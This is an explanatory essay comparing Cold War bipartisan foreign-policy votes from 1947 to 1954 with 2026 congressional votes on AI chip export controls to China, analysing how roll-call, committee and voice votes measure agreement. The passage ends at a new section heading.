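# Cold War bipartisanship as a precedent for agreement on AI and national security

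## What is being compared, and what counts as bipartisan?

From 1947, Democrats and Republicans backed the same broad US foreign and military policy. Its core was containment, which meant preventing Soviet power from spreading without trying to overthrow it where it already ruled. The agreement weakened over the following decades, although some of the policies it produced outlived it. Since 2022 the two parties have again voted together on some security measures, this time on AI, especially limits on selling AI chips to China, but AI in general has become a partisan issue. The Cold War is an obvious precedent to check because it went on long enough to show whether such agreement lasts and what it may conceal.

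The votes of 2026 are hard to interpret, though. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict AI chip sales to China, by 42 to 2 with one member voting present, Roll Call (2026) reported. In March the same committee approved the Chip Security Act, which targets chip smuggling, by 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor. In July the full House passed its version of the yearly defence policy bill by only 216 to 212. Most Democrats voted no and cited the war in Iran, Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

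The two committee votes and the July vote took place at different stages of lawmaking, among different groups of people, and on bills of very different scope, so interpreting them takes some knowledge of Congress. Taken alone, the committee votes would suggest that the parties agree about AI and security, while the July vote might raise doubts that they agree about defence at all.

### AI chips and export controls

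AI chips are the advanced processors that developers use to train and run AI models. American firms, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design them. Partners of the United States, particularly the Taiwanese company TSMC, manufacture them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the chipmaking machines, as Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. China's own chipmakers lag in design and cannot produce as many advanced chips as Chinese AI developers want. The United States exploits this through export controls, rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department decides on chip licences. If it applies a "presumption of denial", an exporter should expect a refusal, whereas "case-by-case review" gives the exporter a real chance of approval.

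Governments treat the chips as a security matter partly because the same processor can serve a commercial chatbot or an army. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave this reason in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), pointing to the role of AI chips on the battlefields of Iran, Russia and Ukraine. The other reason is the broader competition with China over AI. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser whom Khawam quotes, regards the shortage of chips as the main thing that keeps China from overtaking the United States. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accepted the same facts but argued against a ban, because the United States keeps its leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips, whereas a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to catch up. Axios' *Bill to curb chip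 sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) adds a milder argument for allowing sales, that the chips on offer to China are not the most advanced.

### How a security measure becomes law

A bill has to get through several stages, and at most of them someone can decline to take it up. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path. An introduced bill goes to the committee responsible for its subject, where the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which bills get attention. At a meeting called a "markup", committee members vote on amendments to a chosen bill and then on whether to report it, which means recommending it to the full chamber. Many reported bills go no further.

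In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide which bills reach the floor, and they have two main ways to bring one up. "Suspension of the rules" allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, but requires a two-thirds vote. The House can instead consider a bill under terms tailored to it, and then a simple majority is enough. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but ending debate usually takes 60 of its 100 members, so 41 senators can hold up most bills. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which rarely happens. A chip bill the president dislikes can therefore win majorities of both parties and still fail.

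The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defence policy and authorizes military spending, though separate appropriations bills provide the money. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row for which Congress enacted a defence authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Because the bill passes so reliably, members add measures to it that belong to other committees. The negotiated text for fiscal 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has whole divisions on the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. An AI measure that might never get its own floor vote can also pass as part of the NDAA.

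A provision can also be dropped before the final bill. After each chamber settles its position, negotiators, mainly from the two armed services committees, write a compromise that the chambers can accept or reject but not normally amend. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve domestic customers before exporting to China. Khawam writes that it passed the Senate, but that negotiators left it out of the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Such a removal leaves no roll call on the measure itself, so the voting record alone may not show when a popular proposal was dropped.

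The 216 to 212 vote in July came before this last stage, so it shows how the parties viewed the House's version. On 8 December 2026 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) jointly released the compromise text.

### What each kind of vote is worth

A committee vote is the weakest recorded evidence of bipartisanship. It covers only a few dozen members, many of them specialists who have worked together for years. Large margins are common because the chair filters the agenda and committees rarely mark up bills they do not expect to pass. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records two 44 to 0 votes in April 2026, one approving a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations and the other approving a bill about how agencies resolve their disputes over export controls, so 42 to 0 is unremarkable.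 The 42 to 2 vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act is probably better evidence, despite the two dissenters, because Republicans on the committee voted for the bill while Sacks and a group of conservative influencers were attacking it.

Bipartisan support in committee can also disappear on the floor. The defence bill that barely passed the House in July had cleared the House Armed Services Committee in June by 44 to 12, with nearly half of the committee's Democrats in favour, as Mitchell and Timotija reported in *House panel advances $1.15 trillion defense bill after marathon debate*. Only six House Democrats voted for it on the floor.

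In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together and the chair judges which side has won, so nobody records how each member voted. On the House floor, a member who wants a recorded vote needs the support of one-fifth of those present, or of 44 members, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Voting Procedures* (2023) explains. A voice vote suggests that opponents were too few, or cared too little, to force a recorded one. That is some evidence of agreement, but it doesn't show whether everyone supported the bill or thirty members quietly opposed it. Voice votes and recorded votes are also easily confused, as reports on the Chip Security Act show. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill by voice vote, while the official action line, reproduced in WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*, gives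 yeas and nays of 42 to 0.

A final roll-call vote is the best evidence of the three because every member of the chamber takes a recorded position on a text that may become law, and because any agreement between the parties comes when party pressure is greatest. Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University who studies bipartisanship in foreign policy, told Grossmann (2024), in *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan*, that leaders and activists watch floor votes far more closely than bill sponsorship, so some members who cooperate across party lines earlier vote with their party at the end.

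Even so, roll-call votes are an imperfect measure of agreement. Bills considered under suspension of the rules need two-thirds to pass, so leaders have good reason to choose ones that will get it, and the large margins partly reflect that choice. A vote on a package like the NDAA is a vote on everything in it, and sometimes on things outside it. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argued in July that supporting anything on defence amounted to supporting the war in Iran. A Democrat who voted no for that reason was not expressing a view on AI. More generally, Tama argues that voters judge members of Congress on the positions they take and the president on how things turn out. A member may therefore risk little politically by voting for a tough measure on China, whatever its consequences.

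### Thresholds and alignments

In the basic sense, a vote is bipartisan if majorities of both parties are on the same side, and partisan if a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other. Tama uses this 50 per cent test in his book *Bipartisanship in US Foreign Policy*. In an earlier essay for the Social Science Research Council, he also applied a stricter test. There, a vote is strongly bipartisan if at least 90 per cent of each party voted together, and strongly polarized if at least 90 per cent of one party opposed at least 90 per cent of the other. All other votes fall between these two categories. He counts voice votes as strongly bipartisan, which partly explains why that category makes up 56 per cent of the foreign policy votes in his sample.

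Suppose a chamber has 100 members from each party, and a defence bill wins 95 votes to 5 in Party A and 60 to 40 in Party B. It passes by 155 to 45. The vote is bipartisan on the 50 per cent test but not on the 90 per cent test, because only 60 per cent of Party B supported the bill. If 11 of those supporters in Party B switch sides, the party splits 49 to 51. The bill still passes, by 144 to 56, but the 50 per cent test now makes it a partisan vote. The result on the 90 per cent test doesn't change, because Party B was already split. The 50 per cent test is therefore very sensitive to small shifts around the middle of a party, while the 90 per cent test groups together votes that differ a great deal.

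The House passed the final version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA by 312 to 112, with Republicans 197 to 18 in favour and Democrats 115 to 94, according to Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA* (2025). With support from 92 per cent of Republicans and 55 per cent of Democrats, the vote was bipartisan under a 50 per cent threshold but not under a 90 per cent one. The July 2026 vote met even the strict definition of polarization, with Republicans splitting 209 to 7 and Democrats 6 to 205, according to Legis1's breakdown.

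Neither threshold takes account of the president, but Tama's typology does. In "classic" bipartisanship, both parties in Congress support the president's position, as they did when they approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with India. In anti-presidential bipartisanship, both parties act together against the president's position, as they did when they passed sanctions on South Africa's apartheid government in 1986 and, nearly unanimously, on Russia in 2017 over Donald Trump's opposition. In a cross-partisan coalition, part of one party allies with part or all of the other because of splits within the parties. In polarization, one party opposes the other, which Tama finds on climate change and, to a large extent, on immigration.

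The alignments can overlap. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted in 2013 on whether to authorize military action against the Syrian government, seven Democrats and three Republicans were on one side, and five Republicans and two Democrats were on the other. Tama treats this as a cross-partisan coalition because both parties split. By the 50 per cent test it was also a partisan vote, because most Democrats opposed most Republicans. In more recent US policy towards Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, Tama found a mix of party-line disagreement, splits within parties and some cooperation between them, according to a summary by American University (2026).

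The difference between classic and anti-presidential bipartisanship matters for the comparison with the Cold War. People who say that politics should stop at the water's edge generally mean the classic kind, in which both parties support the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales that the Trump administration had allowed, so the committee's 42 to 2 vote looks much more like the anti-presidential kind. Such an agreement may be just as sincere, but it has to get past a veto.

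### Three meanings of "lasting"

An agreement may count as lasting because the votes stayed lopsided, because the policy stayed in force, or because the government enforced it, and it can meet some of these tests while failing others.

In the 42 to 2 vote of January 2026, members of both parties agreed on a restriction that the executive branch had just loosened. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers. The department could do this because the restriction was a regulation it had issued and could rewrite. A statute is harder to undo because its repeal must go through the whole legislative process again, from committee to president. A law can therefore stay in force long after the majority that passed it has gone, and in that case its survival is poor evidence that anyone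 still agrees with it.

Enforcement is a separate matter. By March 2026, US prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers while export controls were in force. Under the January rule, exporters certify that their Chinese customers have checks to keep the chips from the military. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubt that anyone can verify this, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China.

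The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in technical measures that detect smuggling, but it leaves open which chips China may buy. A member who wants to sell the H200 to China and a member who wants to ban every sale could both vote for it, so a 42-to-0 vote doesn't show that members agree on what to sell.

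## How did the two parties come to agree on foreign policy after 1945?

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1946. For the next two years Harry Truman, a Democrat, needed their votes to fund his efforts to contain the Soviet Union, and any treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Arthur Vandenberg, the Michigan Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in those years, did more than anyone else to win Truman the votes he needed.

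Vandenberg argued before the Second World War that the United States should avoid all foreign entanglements, but the attack on Pearl Harbor changed his mind, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Vandenberg Resolution Leads To North Atlantic Treaty*. Dean Acheson, who became Truman's secretary of state in 1949, gave much of the credit for this change to Cordell Hull, an earlier secretary of state. In *Dean Acheson Oral History Interview* (Wilson and McKinzie, 1971), Acheson recalled that Hull told Vandenberg about the world beyond Grand Rapids and that Vandenberg listened as if Marco Polo had come home.

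In an encyclopedia entry on bipartisanship, the historian Randall Woods writes that the method required a president to set the policy, give leaders of both parties full information, put members of both on delegations to important conferences, and accept changes to his bills and treaties. Woods also quotes a more modest definition from the political scientist H. Bradford Westerfield, in which the president works with enough influential members of the opposition to keep their party from uniting against him. Westerfield's definition better describes the votes of 1947 to 1949.

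### Greece and Turkey, 1947

In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer support the Greek government, which was fighting a Communist insurgency, or Turkey, which was under Soviet pressure. Truman briefed leaders of both parties at the White House before he spoke publicly. Vandenberg offered his support on condition that Truman put the case to Congress and the country as starkly as it had been put at the briefing. On 12 March Truman asked Congress for $400 million and presented the request as part of a general policy of helping free peoples resist takeover. This policy became known as the Truman Doctrine.

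Vandenberg's committee, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, began closed hearings the next day. It did not publish the transcripts until January 1973, when they appeared as *Legislative Origins of the Truman Doctrine*.

The Senate passed the aid bill on 22 April by 67 to 23. The New York Times ran Trussell's (1947) report, *Senate, 67-23, Votes Greek-Turkish Aid*, under the headline "Party lines merge". Democrats held 45 seats, so at least 22 of the votes in favour were Republican. Edwin Johnson, a Colorado Democrat, failed to strip out the military aid. The Truman Library notes that he did secure an amendment stating that the United States would not underwrite American oil companies' agreements elsewhere in the Middle East. The House passed the bill on 9 May by 287 to 108, according to the roll-call database Voteview.

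The opponents came from both parties. Time's *Congress' Week* (1947) placed the Senate opposition on the extreme left, which worried about the country's moral position, and the extreme right, which worried about the cost. In the House, Republican leaders let members vote as they chose, and Time reported four days of bitter debate in which old political enemies took the same side. That freedom mattered because some Republicans disliked a doctrine named after Truman, whom they expected to run against in 1948. When Truman signed the law, he praised the "overwhelming majorities in both Houses" (Truman Library, 1947).

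### The Marshall Plan, step by step

George Marshall, then secretary of state, proposed the plan in a speech at Harvard in June 1947, saying the United States would help pay for a recovery programme if European governments drew one up together. From 1948 to 1951 the United States gave sixteen countries $13.2 billion, roughly $180 billion in today's money, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Marshall Plan*.

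Before there was a bill, Vandenberg first asked for people outside the government to work out what the country could afford. Truman appointed a committee of business leaders, union officials and academics under his commerce secretary, Averell Harriman. This gave Republicans who distrusted the State Department's figures another set. Over the following winter, Marshall and Vandenberg met privately at Blair House, the president's guest house, and settled much of the bill before Vandenberg's Senate committee voted on it.

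The administration made concessions on money and on control. It had wanted the law to mention a total of $17 billion over a little more than four years, but Vandenberg had the figure removed so that Congress would decide the amount each year. That was a bigger concession than the cut to the first instalment, which fell from $6.8 billion for fifteen months to $5.3 billion for twelve, or from about $450 million a month to about $440 million.

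The larger change was in who controlled the programme. A new agency outside the State Department, the Economic Cooperation Administration, would run it, with a businessman in charge. Truman chose Paul Hoffman, a Republican car-company president whom Vandenberg favoured. Wilson and McKinzie, who had read the documents, suggested to Acheson that the State Department could veto some of the agency's actions but could not direct it. Acheson thought they were probably right.

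Officials changed how they presented the threat as the plan moved toward passage. At Harvard, Marshall had said the plan was aimed at hunger and poverty, not at any particular country. In February 1948, after the Senate committee had approved the bill but before the full Senate debated it, Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. Vandenberg opened the debate on 1 March by urging "prompt passage" in the name of "peace, stability, and freedom" (the speech is listed in the Marshall Foundation's *Support for the Passage of the Economic Cooperation Act of 1948*). On 17 March, with the bill before the House, Truman told Congress that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to peace. By the time he signed the law, he was calling it "America's answer to the challenge facing the free world" (Truman Library, 1948). Acheson later offered a general defence of speaking to the public this way. In a passage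 quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he wrote that most people had perhaps ten minutes a day for foreign affairs, and that if officials made their points "clearer than truth", so did most other educators.

It is hard to say how many votes the alarm over the Czech coup won for the Marshall Plan. The plan had the support of 80 per cent of those voting in the Senate and 82 per cent in the House, compared with 74 and 73 per cent for the earlier aid to Greece and Turkey. The coup may explain some of that rise, but so may Vandenberg's changes, or the fact that the plan was mostly economic aid while the earlier bill had included arms.

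The hardest fight in the Senate was over the amount of aid. Robert Taft of Ohio, the leading conservative Republican, proposed cutting the first year from $5.3 billion to $4 billion. He lost by 31 to 56 on 12 March, with Republicans split 23 to 24, according to Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2026), a blog post on the roll calls. Taft then voted for the bill, which the Senate passed by 69 to 17 after a session of more than eleven hours. Republicans favoured it by 31 to 13 and Democrats by 38 to 4. A wire report from the time, preserved in Papers Past as *U.S. Senate Passes Aid Bill for Europe*, called the result a triumph for Vandenberg, who had repeatedly asked senators to reject major amendments. He could do this partly because he had already won his own changes in private.

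The House followed on 31 March, voting 329 to 74 in favour. Republicans voted 171 to 61 for it and Democrats 158 to 11, according to Fascinating Politics. Both members of the American Labor Party voted no. Two days later the House accepted the final text by 318 to 75, in Voteview's count, and the Senate accepted it by voice vote.

Outside Congress, the best-known opponent on the left was Henry Wallace, a former Democratic vice president, who called the Marshall Plan a "martial plan". He thought it would split the world into hostile camps and give business more influence at home, according to the encyclopedia entry *Economic Cooperation Act of 1948 (Marshall Plan)*. He ran for president in 1948 as a third-party candidate and won more than a million votes.

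### The Vandenberg Resolution and the North Atlantic Treaty

The next step was a military alliance, and the Senate gave its advice before the negotiators had a text. Vandenberg wrote a resolution, which the Senate adopted on 11 June 1948. *The Vandenberg Resolution (Senate Resolution 239)* (1948), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, first reaffirms that the United States seeks peace through the United Nations. It then advises the president to make clear that the country would exercise its right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack affected its security. The resolution had no legal force, but senators who had asked for an alliance in June 1948 would find it politically awkward to reject one in 1949.

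Democrats won back both chambers that November, so a Democratic Senate voted on the treaty. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the 81st Congress, First Session* (1949), Acheson reminded the Senate of its own advice, the resolution it had adopted by an "overwhelming vote". He wrote that the negotiators had treated the resolution as their directive, had even copied some of its language, and had consulted the Foreign Relations Committee throughout. The committee supported the treaty unanimously.

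Many senators who planned to vote yes disagreed about what the treaty obliged the United States to do. Each member promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Under Article 3, members also promised "mutual aid", and the administration was about to ask for money to arm Europe. George Aiken, a Vermont Republican, said he would vote for the treaty but accepted no commitment, moral or otherwise, to vote for the arms. Claude Pepper, a Florida Democrat, thought the arms mattered less than the promise to fight, because it meant giving up the country's freedom to stay neutral. Taft, who opposed the treaty, believed it obliged the United States to supply arms and would set off an arms race.

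Kenneth Wherry of Nebraska, with Taft and Arthur Watkins of Utah, proposed a reservation stating that Article 3 of the treaty did not commit any member to supply weapons. The treaty's supporters had been telling colleagues much the same thing for weeks, but they still voted the reservation down, 74 to 21. Acheson had warned that reservations would cast doubt on American determination and that some could force new negotiations with eleven other governments. The Senate rejected by even wider margins two more reservations about Congress's freedom to decide on the use of force.

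The Senate then approved the North Atlantic Treaty on 21 July 1949, giving the United States its first peacetime military alliance outside the Western Hemisphere, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The vote was 82 to 13, with Democrats in favour by 50 to 2 and Republicans by 32 to 11. The party totals come from sorting the names in the Congressional Record, which doesn't print parties beside them. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gives the vote as 83 to 13 in *The Myth of a Bipartisan Golden Age for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2024), but the Record lists only 82 names in favour. The extra vote may be that of Allen Ellender of Louisiana, the only absentee, who the Record notes would have voted yes.

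| Roll call | Result | Republicans with the administration | Democrats with the administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taft's cut to the Marshall Plan, Senate, 1948 | Failed 31–56 | 24 of 47 (51%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Marshall Plan, Senate, 1948 | Passed 69–17 | 31 of 44 (70%) | 38 of 42 (90%) |
| Marshall Plan, House, 1948 | Passed 329–74 | 171 of 232 (74%) | 158 of 169 (93%) |
| Reservation on arms, Senate, 1949 | Failed 21–74 | 25 of 43 (58%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
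| North Atlantic Treaty, Senate, 1949 | Approved 82–13 | 32 of 43 (74%) | 50 of 52 (96%) |

All five votes were bipartisan in the basic sense and of the classic kind, with majorities of both parties behind the president, but none passes Tama's 90 per cent test for strong bipartisanship. More than a quarter of Republicans voted against the Marshall Plan in each chamber and against the treaty, and the party split almost in half on the two attempts to limit these commitments. A cartoon from the time, reproduced on the National Archives' teaching site DocsTeach, shows Taft quarrelling over the treaty with John Foster Dulles, another Republican senator, while Vandenberg and the Democratic chairman, Tom Connally, agree with each other.

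### How much say did Congress have?

Critics of this record think Truman used the word "bipartisan" to stifle dissent. The online encyclopedia American Foreign Relations argues that he equated his own principles with bipartisanship and treated attacks from Congress as mere partisanship when they were legitimate challenges from another branch of government. Vandenberg admitted that issues tended to reach Congress only when it had little choice left. The entry also cites Acheson's phrase "the Vandenberg treatment", which meant giving the senator small concessions and public praise.

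Acheson readily told Wilson and McKinzie that bipartisanship was "a magnificent fraud" and a necessary one. He thought it ideal for a president, because nobody could run the country under its Constitution any other way. The trick, he said, was to claim that politics stops at the seaboard and that anyone who denies it is a crook and no patriot. By Acheson's account, Vandenberg partly understood this. He complained that if an isolationist Democrat ran against him in Michigan, Truman would still pose for photographs with an arm around the Democrat.

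He was 78 when he said this, and he plainly enjoyed shocking his interviewers. He also told them that the Republican Congress of 1947 to 1949 was the best on foreign policy in the country's history, and that he had told Truman he should be ashamed of campaigning against it as a "do-nothing" Congress. He said consultation took a lot of work, because Connally and Vandenberg behaved like rival opera stars and there was a row if he took one to lunch without the other. An administration that controlled Congress would have had little reason to make that effort. The changes to the Marshall Plan are also evidence against the fraud theory, since the State Department lost control of the largest programme it had ever proposed.

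American Foreign Relations qualifies its own criticism by noting that Congress gave up much of its role willingly, and at times seemed eager to give the president more power than he wanted. The critics have a stronger case about who was left out of the consultation, which ran mainly through Vandenberg and his committee. Taft, who spoke for a large part of the Republican Party, believed that the opposition's job was to oppose, and a president could make such opposition look disloyal by calling his own policy bipartisan.

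### What the agreement left out

The parties disagreed most about China. In 1947 William Knowland, a senator from California, and Walter Judd, a Minnesota congressman, led a large group of Republicans who wanted the United States to turn towards East Asia and support the Nationalists in China's civil war, according to American Foreign Relations. Truman gave the Nationalists limited help and no troops. The law that created the Marshall Plan also included some aid for China, which gave these Republicans part of what they wanted. But the Communists won the war in 1949, and Republicans blamed the administration.

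Votes on aid to South Korea suggest that the parties agreed much less on Asia. According to Voteview, the Senate passed an aid bill in October 1949 by 48 to 13, a margin close to the Marshall Plan's, but the House passed it in February 1950 by only 240 to 134, or 64 per cent of those voting. The parties also quarrelled over trade with Communist countries.

That same month Joseph McCarthy, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, began to claim that Communists were working in the State Department. Shapell's *Truman-Acheson Friendship* (2024) recounts that by December 1950 the opposition was pressing Truman to dismiss Acheson. In June 1951 McCarthy attacked Marshall as well. Yet McCarthy had supported the European alliance whose builders he now accused of treason, voting in 1949 for the North Atlantic Treaty and against all three reservations.

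#### Korea

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman sent troops without asking Congress for a vote. According to American Foreign Relations, several senior members had asked him to leave Congress out of the decision. There is therefore no roll call on entering the war to show where the parties stood. Polls suggest broad public support. Friedman reports that Gallup found 78 per cent of Americans in favour of intervening and 15 per cent against.

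That autumn, after driving the invaders back, Truman sent his forces into North Korea to destroy its army and perhaps unite Korea. China entered the war, and the fighting dragged on. In April 1951 the Republican leader in the House read out a letter in which Truman's commander, Douglas MacArthur, backed a wider war. Truman dismissed MacArthur days later, and Republicans took up the general's cause. By 1952, 35 per cent of Americans thought the war had been worth fighting, and 55 per cent did not.

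Friedman attributes the division to the change of aim, from defending a country against invasion to remaking its neighbour. The timing fits, but the polls can't separate the effect of the new aim from that of the Chinese intervention, heavy casualties and stalemate that followed. Those might have turned people against a purely defensive war too.

#### The Great Debate of 1951

The Korean War also reopened the argument over Europe. At the treaty hearings in 1949, a senator had asked Acheson whether the United States would be expected to send substantial numbers of troops to Europe, and Acheson had answered with an absolute no. By the end of 1950, Truman was preparing to send four more divisions. Taft replied in January 1951 that the president had no power to do so without Congress, and Wherry introduced a resolution to stop the troops until Congress had settled a policy. The three-month argument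 that followed became known as the Great Debate.

Opponents of the deployment were not against military strength. *The Republican Party's Other Right* (Buck, 2025) quotes Herbert Hoover, the former Republican president, who wanted the country to practise "watchful waiting" while "arming to the teeth". Conservatives like him would pay for forces to defend the Western Hemisphere but objected to a permanent garrison overseas.

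On 4 April the Senate voted 69 to 21 for a nonbinding resolution that approved the four divisions and said the president should send no more without further approval from Congress. Truman got his troops and his critics got a statement of principle, so both could claim to have won. Vandenberg, who had been ill for more than a year, died two weeks later.

Historians often say that Dwight Eisenhower, the Republican who became president in 1953, defeated this wing of his party within a few years. Buck disputes that, using 3,680 roll-call votes on foreign aid, diplomacy and the military between 1935 and 1992. For each group in Congress, he calculated the share of votes cast against an active foreign policy. On foreign aid, the Republican right's share never fell below 50 per cent in the early Cold War, and it rose in the later 1950s. His method probably overstates the hostility somewhat, because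 he counts a vote to cut or limit a programme as opposition. Taft's amendment to the Marshall Plan would count as opposition, although Taft then voted for the plan.

Buck attributes much of the agreement to the deaths of senators who opposed intervention, rather than to persuasion. Eight Republican senators with records of opposing intervention died in office between 1945 and 1957, and only one was eventually replaced by someone who shared his views. When Hugh Butler of Nebraska died in 1954, conservatives in the state wanted his seat to go to Howard Buffett, a former congressman who had opposed the draft and the Korean War. Eisenhower's supporters there blocked Buffett and held the seat for Roman Hruska, who then supported American foreign policy fairly consistently for more than twenty years.

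#### The Bricker Amendment

Eisenhower's worst fight over treaties was with his own party. John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, feared that United Nations agreements on economic and social questions could change American law from outside. In 1953 he proposed a constitutional amendment under which, in Friedman's summary, no international agreement would be valid without the approval of Congress. Sixty-four of the 96 senators put their names to it, exactly the two-thirds that a constitutional amendment needs in the Senate.

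In 1949 Bricker had supported the reservation on arms and then voted for the Atlantic alliance treaty. Senators could accept a defence pact with Western Europe and still want to stop the next president from signing a convention on human rights. Eisenhower opposed the amendment but gave its supporters part of what they wanted by declaring that he would not back any new UN-sponsored conventions on economic and social matters. In February 1954 a softened version won 60 votes to 31 in the Senate, one vote short of two-thirds.

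## What held the agreement together?

The parties cooperated on foreign policy much more than they had before the war, despite fights like the one over the Bricker Amendment. *Dead Center* (Kupchan and Trubowitz, 2007) compares foreign and domestic roll-call votes in Congress between the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Tet Offensive in Vietnam in 1968. The parties voted together on nearly three in four foreign policy votes, but on only about half of the domestic ones. The paper's definition of voting together is slightly generous because it counts near majorities as well as majorities, but it applies to both kinds of vote, so the gap is probably real.

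Scholars have proposed four main explanations for this cooperation: a shared outside threat, parties that overlapped in ideology and region, material bargains, and presidents who shared decisions and credit with the other party. The evidence is strongest for overlap. There is also good evidence that sharing decisions won particular votes in the 1940s, but less evidence that it could sustain agreement for decades. The Soviet threat very likely helped to start the agreement, but the general claim that danger unites parties holds up poorly when tested. It is plausible that Truman won support for rearmament by making domestic concessions, but evidence linking those concessions to votes in Congress is missing. The early agenda was also fairly narrow, as Friedman stresses, which would have made agreement easier regardless of these other factors.

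### A shared outside threat

The Soviet threat could have united the parties in two ways. It gave both of them a reason to want allies and a large military, because the United States could not contain the Soviet Union alone. It also made dissent politically risky. Kupchan and Trubowitz argue that fear of looking soft on communism kept politicians from moving too far left, while fear of nuclear war kept them from moving too far right. In their account, Barry Goldwater and George McGovern ignored these fears and lost the presidential elections of 1964 and 1972 as a result.

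The timing gives this account some support, since bipartisan voting on foreign policy fell after the Second World War ended and recovered when the Cold War began. But that is a single recovery, and it came just as Republicans took control of Congress and Truman began consulting Vandenberg, so the votes alone can't show which of these three changes mattered.

The parties quarrelled over the Korean War while American troops were fighting in it, and bipartisan voting returned with the armistice of 1953. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that danger unites parties, since they should then have been closest during the fighting.

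Politicians who agreed that the Soviet Union was dangerous could still disagree about what to do. According to *Domestic politics, international pressure*, Republican and Democratic presidents differed systematically in how they divided the Pentagon's money during the Cold War. Buck argues that world conditions after 1945 did not make even American acceptance of a leading role inevitable, since opposition to intervention survived for a long time on the Republican right.

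Rachel Myrick, a political scientist who discusses her wider work in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026), has tested the threat claim in three studies. She objects that the usual argument compares whole eras. The Soviet Union collapsed around the time the South was turning Republican and party discipline in Congress was tightening, so a rise in partisanship after 1991 fits several explanations equally well. She looked instead at what happened around individual crises.

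For her first study, Myrick collected speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 about 30 countries that had at some point triggered a security crisis for the United States, 71 crises in all. For each country in each two-year Congress, she trained software to predict a speaker's party from the words of the speech. Accuracy of 50 per cent, no better than chance, means the parties talk about that country in much the same way, and higher accuracy means they talk about it more differently. If crises unite the parties, accuracy should fall during a crisis.

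Crises did little to bring the parties together. The estimated changes were small, and the fall in accuracy was statistically significant in only one version of the main analysis. Limiting the test to crises that involved the Soviet Union, or that turned violent, made little difference. Crises do seem to have brought the parties together in the distant past, but a handful of cases before 1940 account for most of that effect. Since 1940, partisanship in talk about crises has followed partisanship in American politics generally, which was low in the early Cold War and rose from the 1970s.

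In the second study, Myrick used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap in presidential approval between Democrats and Republicans in the public. The gap narrowed by roughly 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during crises, but half of that effect had gone by the next survey, typically a week or two later. There was some evidence that the effect lasted longer when a crisis turned violent. Polarization in Congress explained far more of the variation in the gap than crises did.

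#### An experiment on China

The third study was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth read nothing. The others read a short report, based on a real assessment by US intelligence agencies, about China's growing military and economic reach, its spying and its ability to attack American infrastructure. Half of these readers were told that the report came from nonpartisan experts, and half that it came from the Trump administration, alongside a picture of Donald Trump. Some versions also warned of an ideological battle over democracy and human rights.

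When experts gave the warning, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on how threatening they thought China was. The gap between them was about a third as large as among people who had read no warning. When Trump gave the same warning, the gap was twice as large as in that group, because Republicans became more alarmed and Democrats' views didn't change.

Agreeing about the threat did not lead people to agree on what to do. Even the experts' version failed to bring the parties together on whether military force against China would be acceptable, and Trump's version widened that gap by about nine percentage points, roughly doubling it. Reading about China also did not make people noticeably warmer towards the other party. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between their ratings of the two parties fell by only one to three points, which could easily be chance, and the ideological warning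 didn't help either.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a new danger will unite parties that are already far apart, but weaker evidence about the effect of the Soviet threat. A study of crises compares Congresses that had one with Congresses that did not, so it would probably miss the effect of a threat that was present in every Congress for forty years. Reading a page about China is also very different from living through the Berlin blockade. Myrick answers that if the theory works only for the Soviet Union, it rests on the same case that inspired it, and nobody can test it. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat the Cold War as proof of a general rule.

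The experiment suggests why the threat might have worked better in 1947, when Republicans heard about the Soviet danger from Vandenberg, a senator from their own party, as well as from Truman.

### Parties that overlapped in ideology and region

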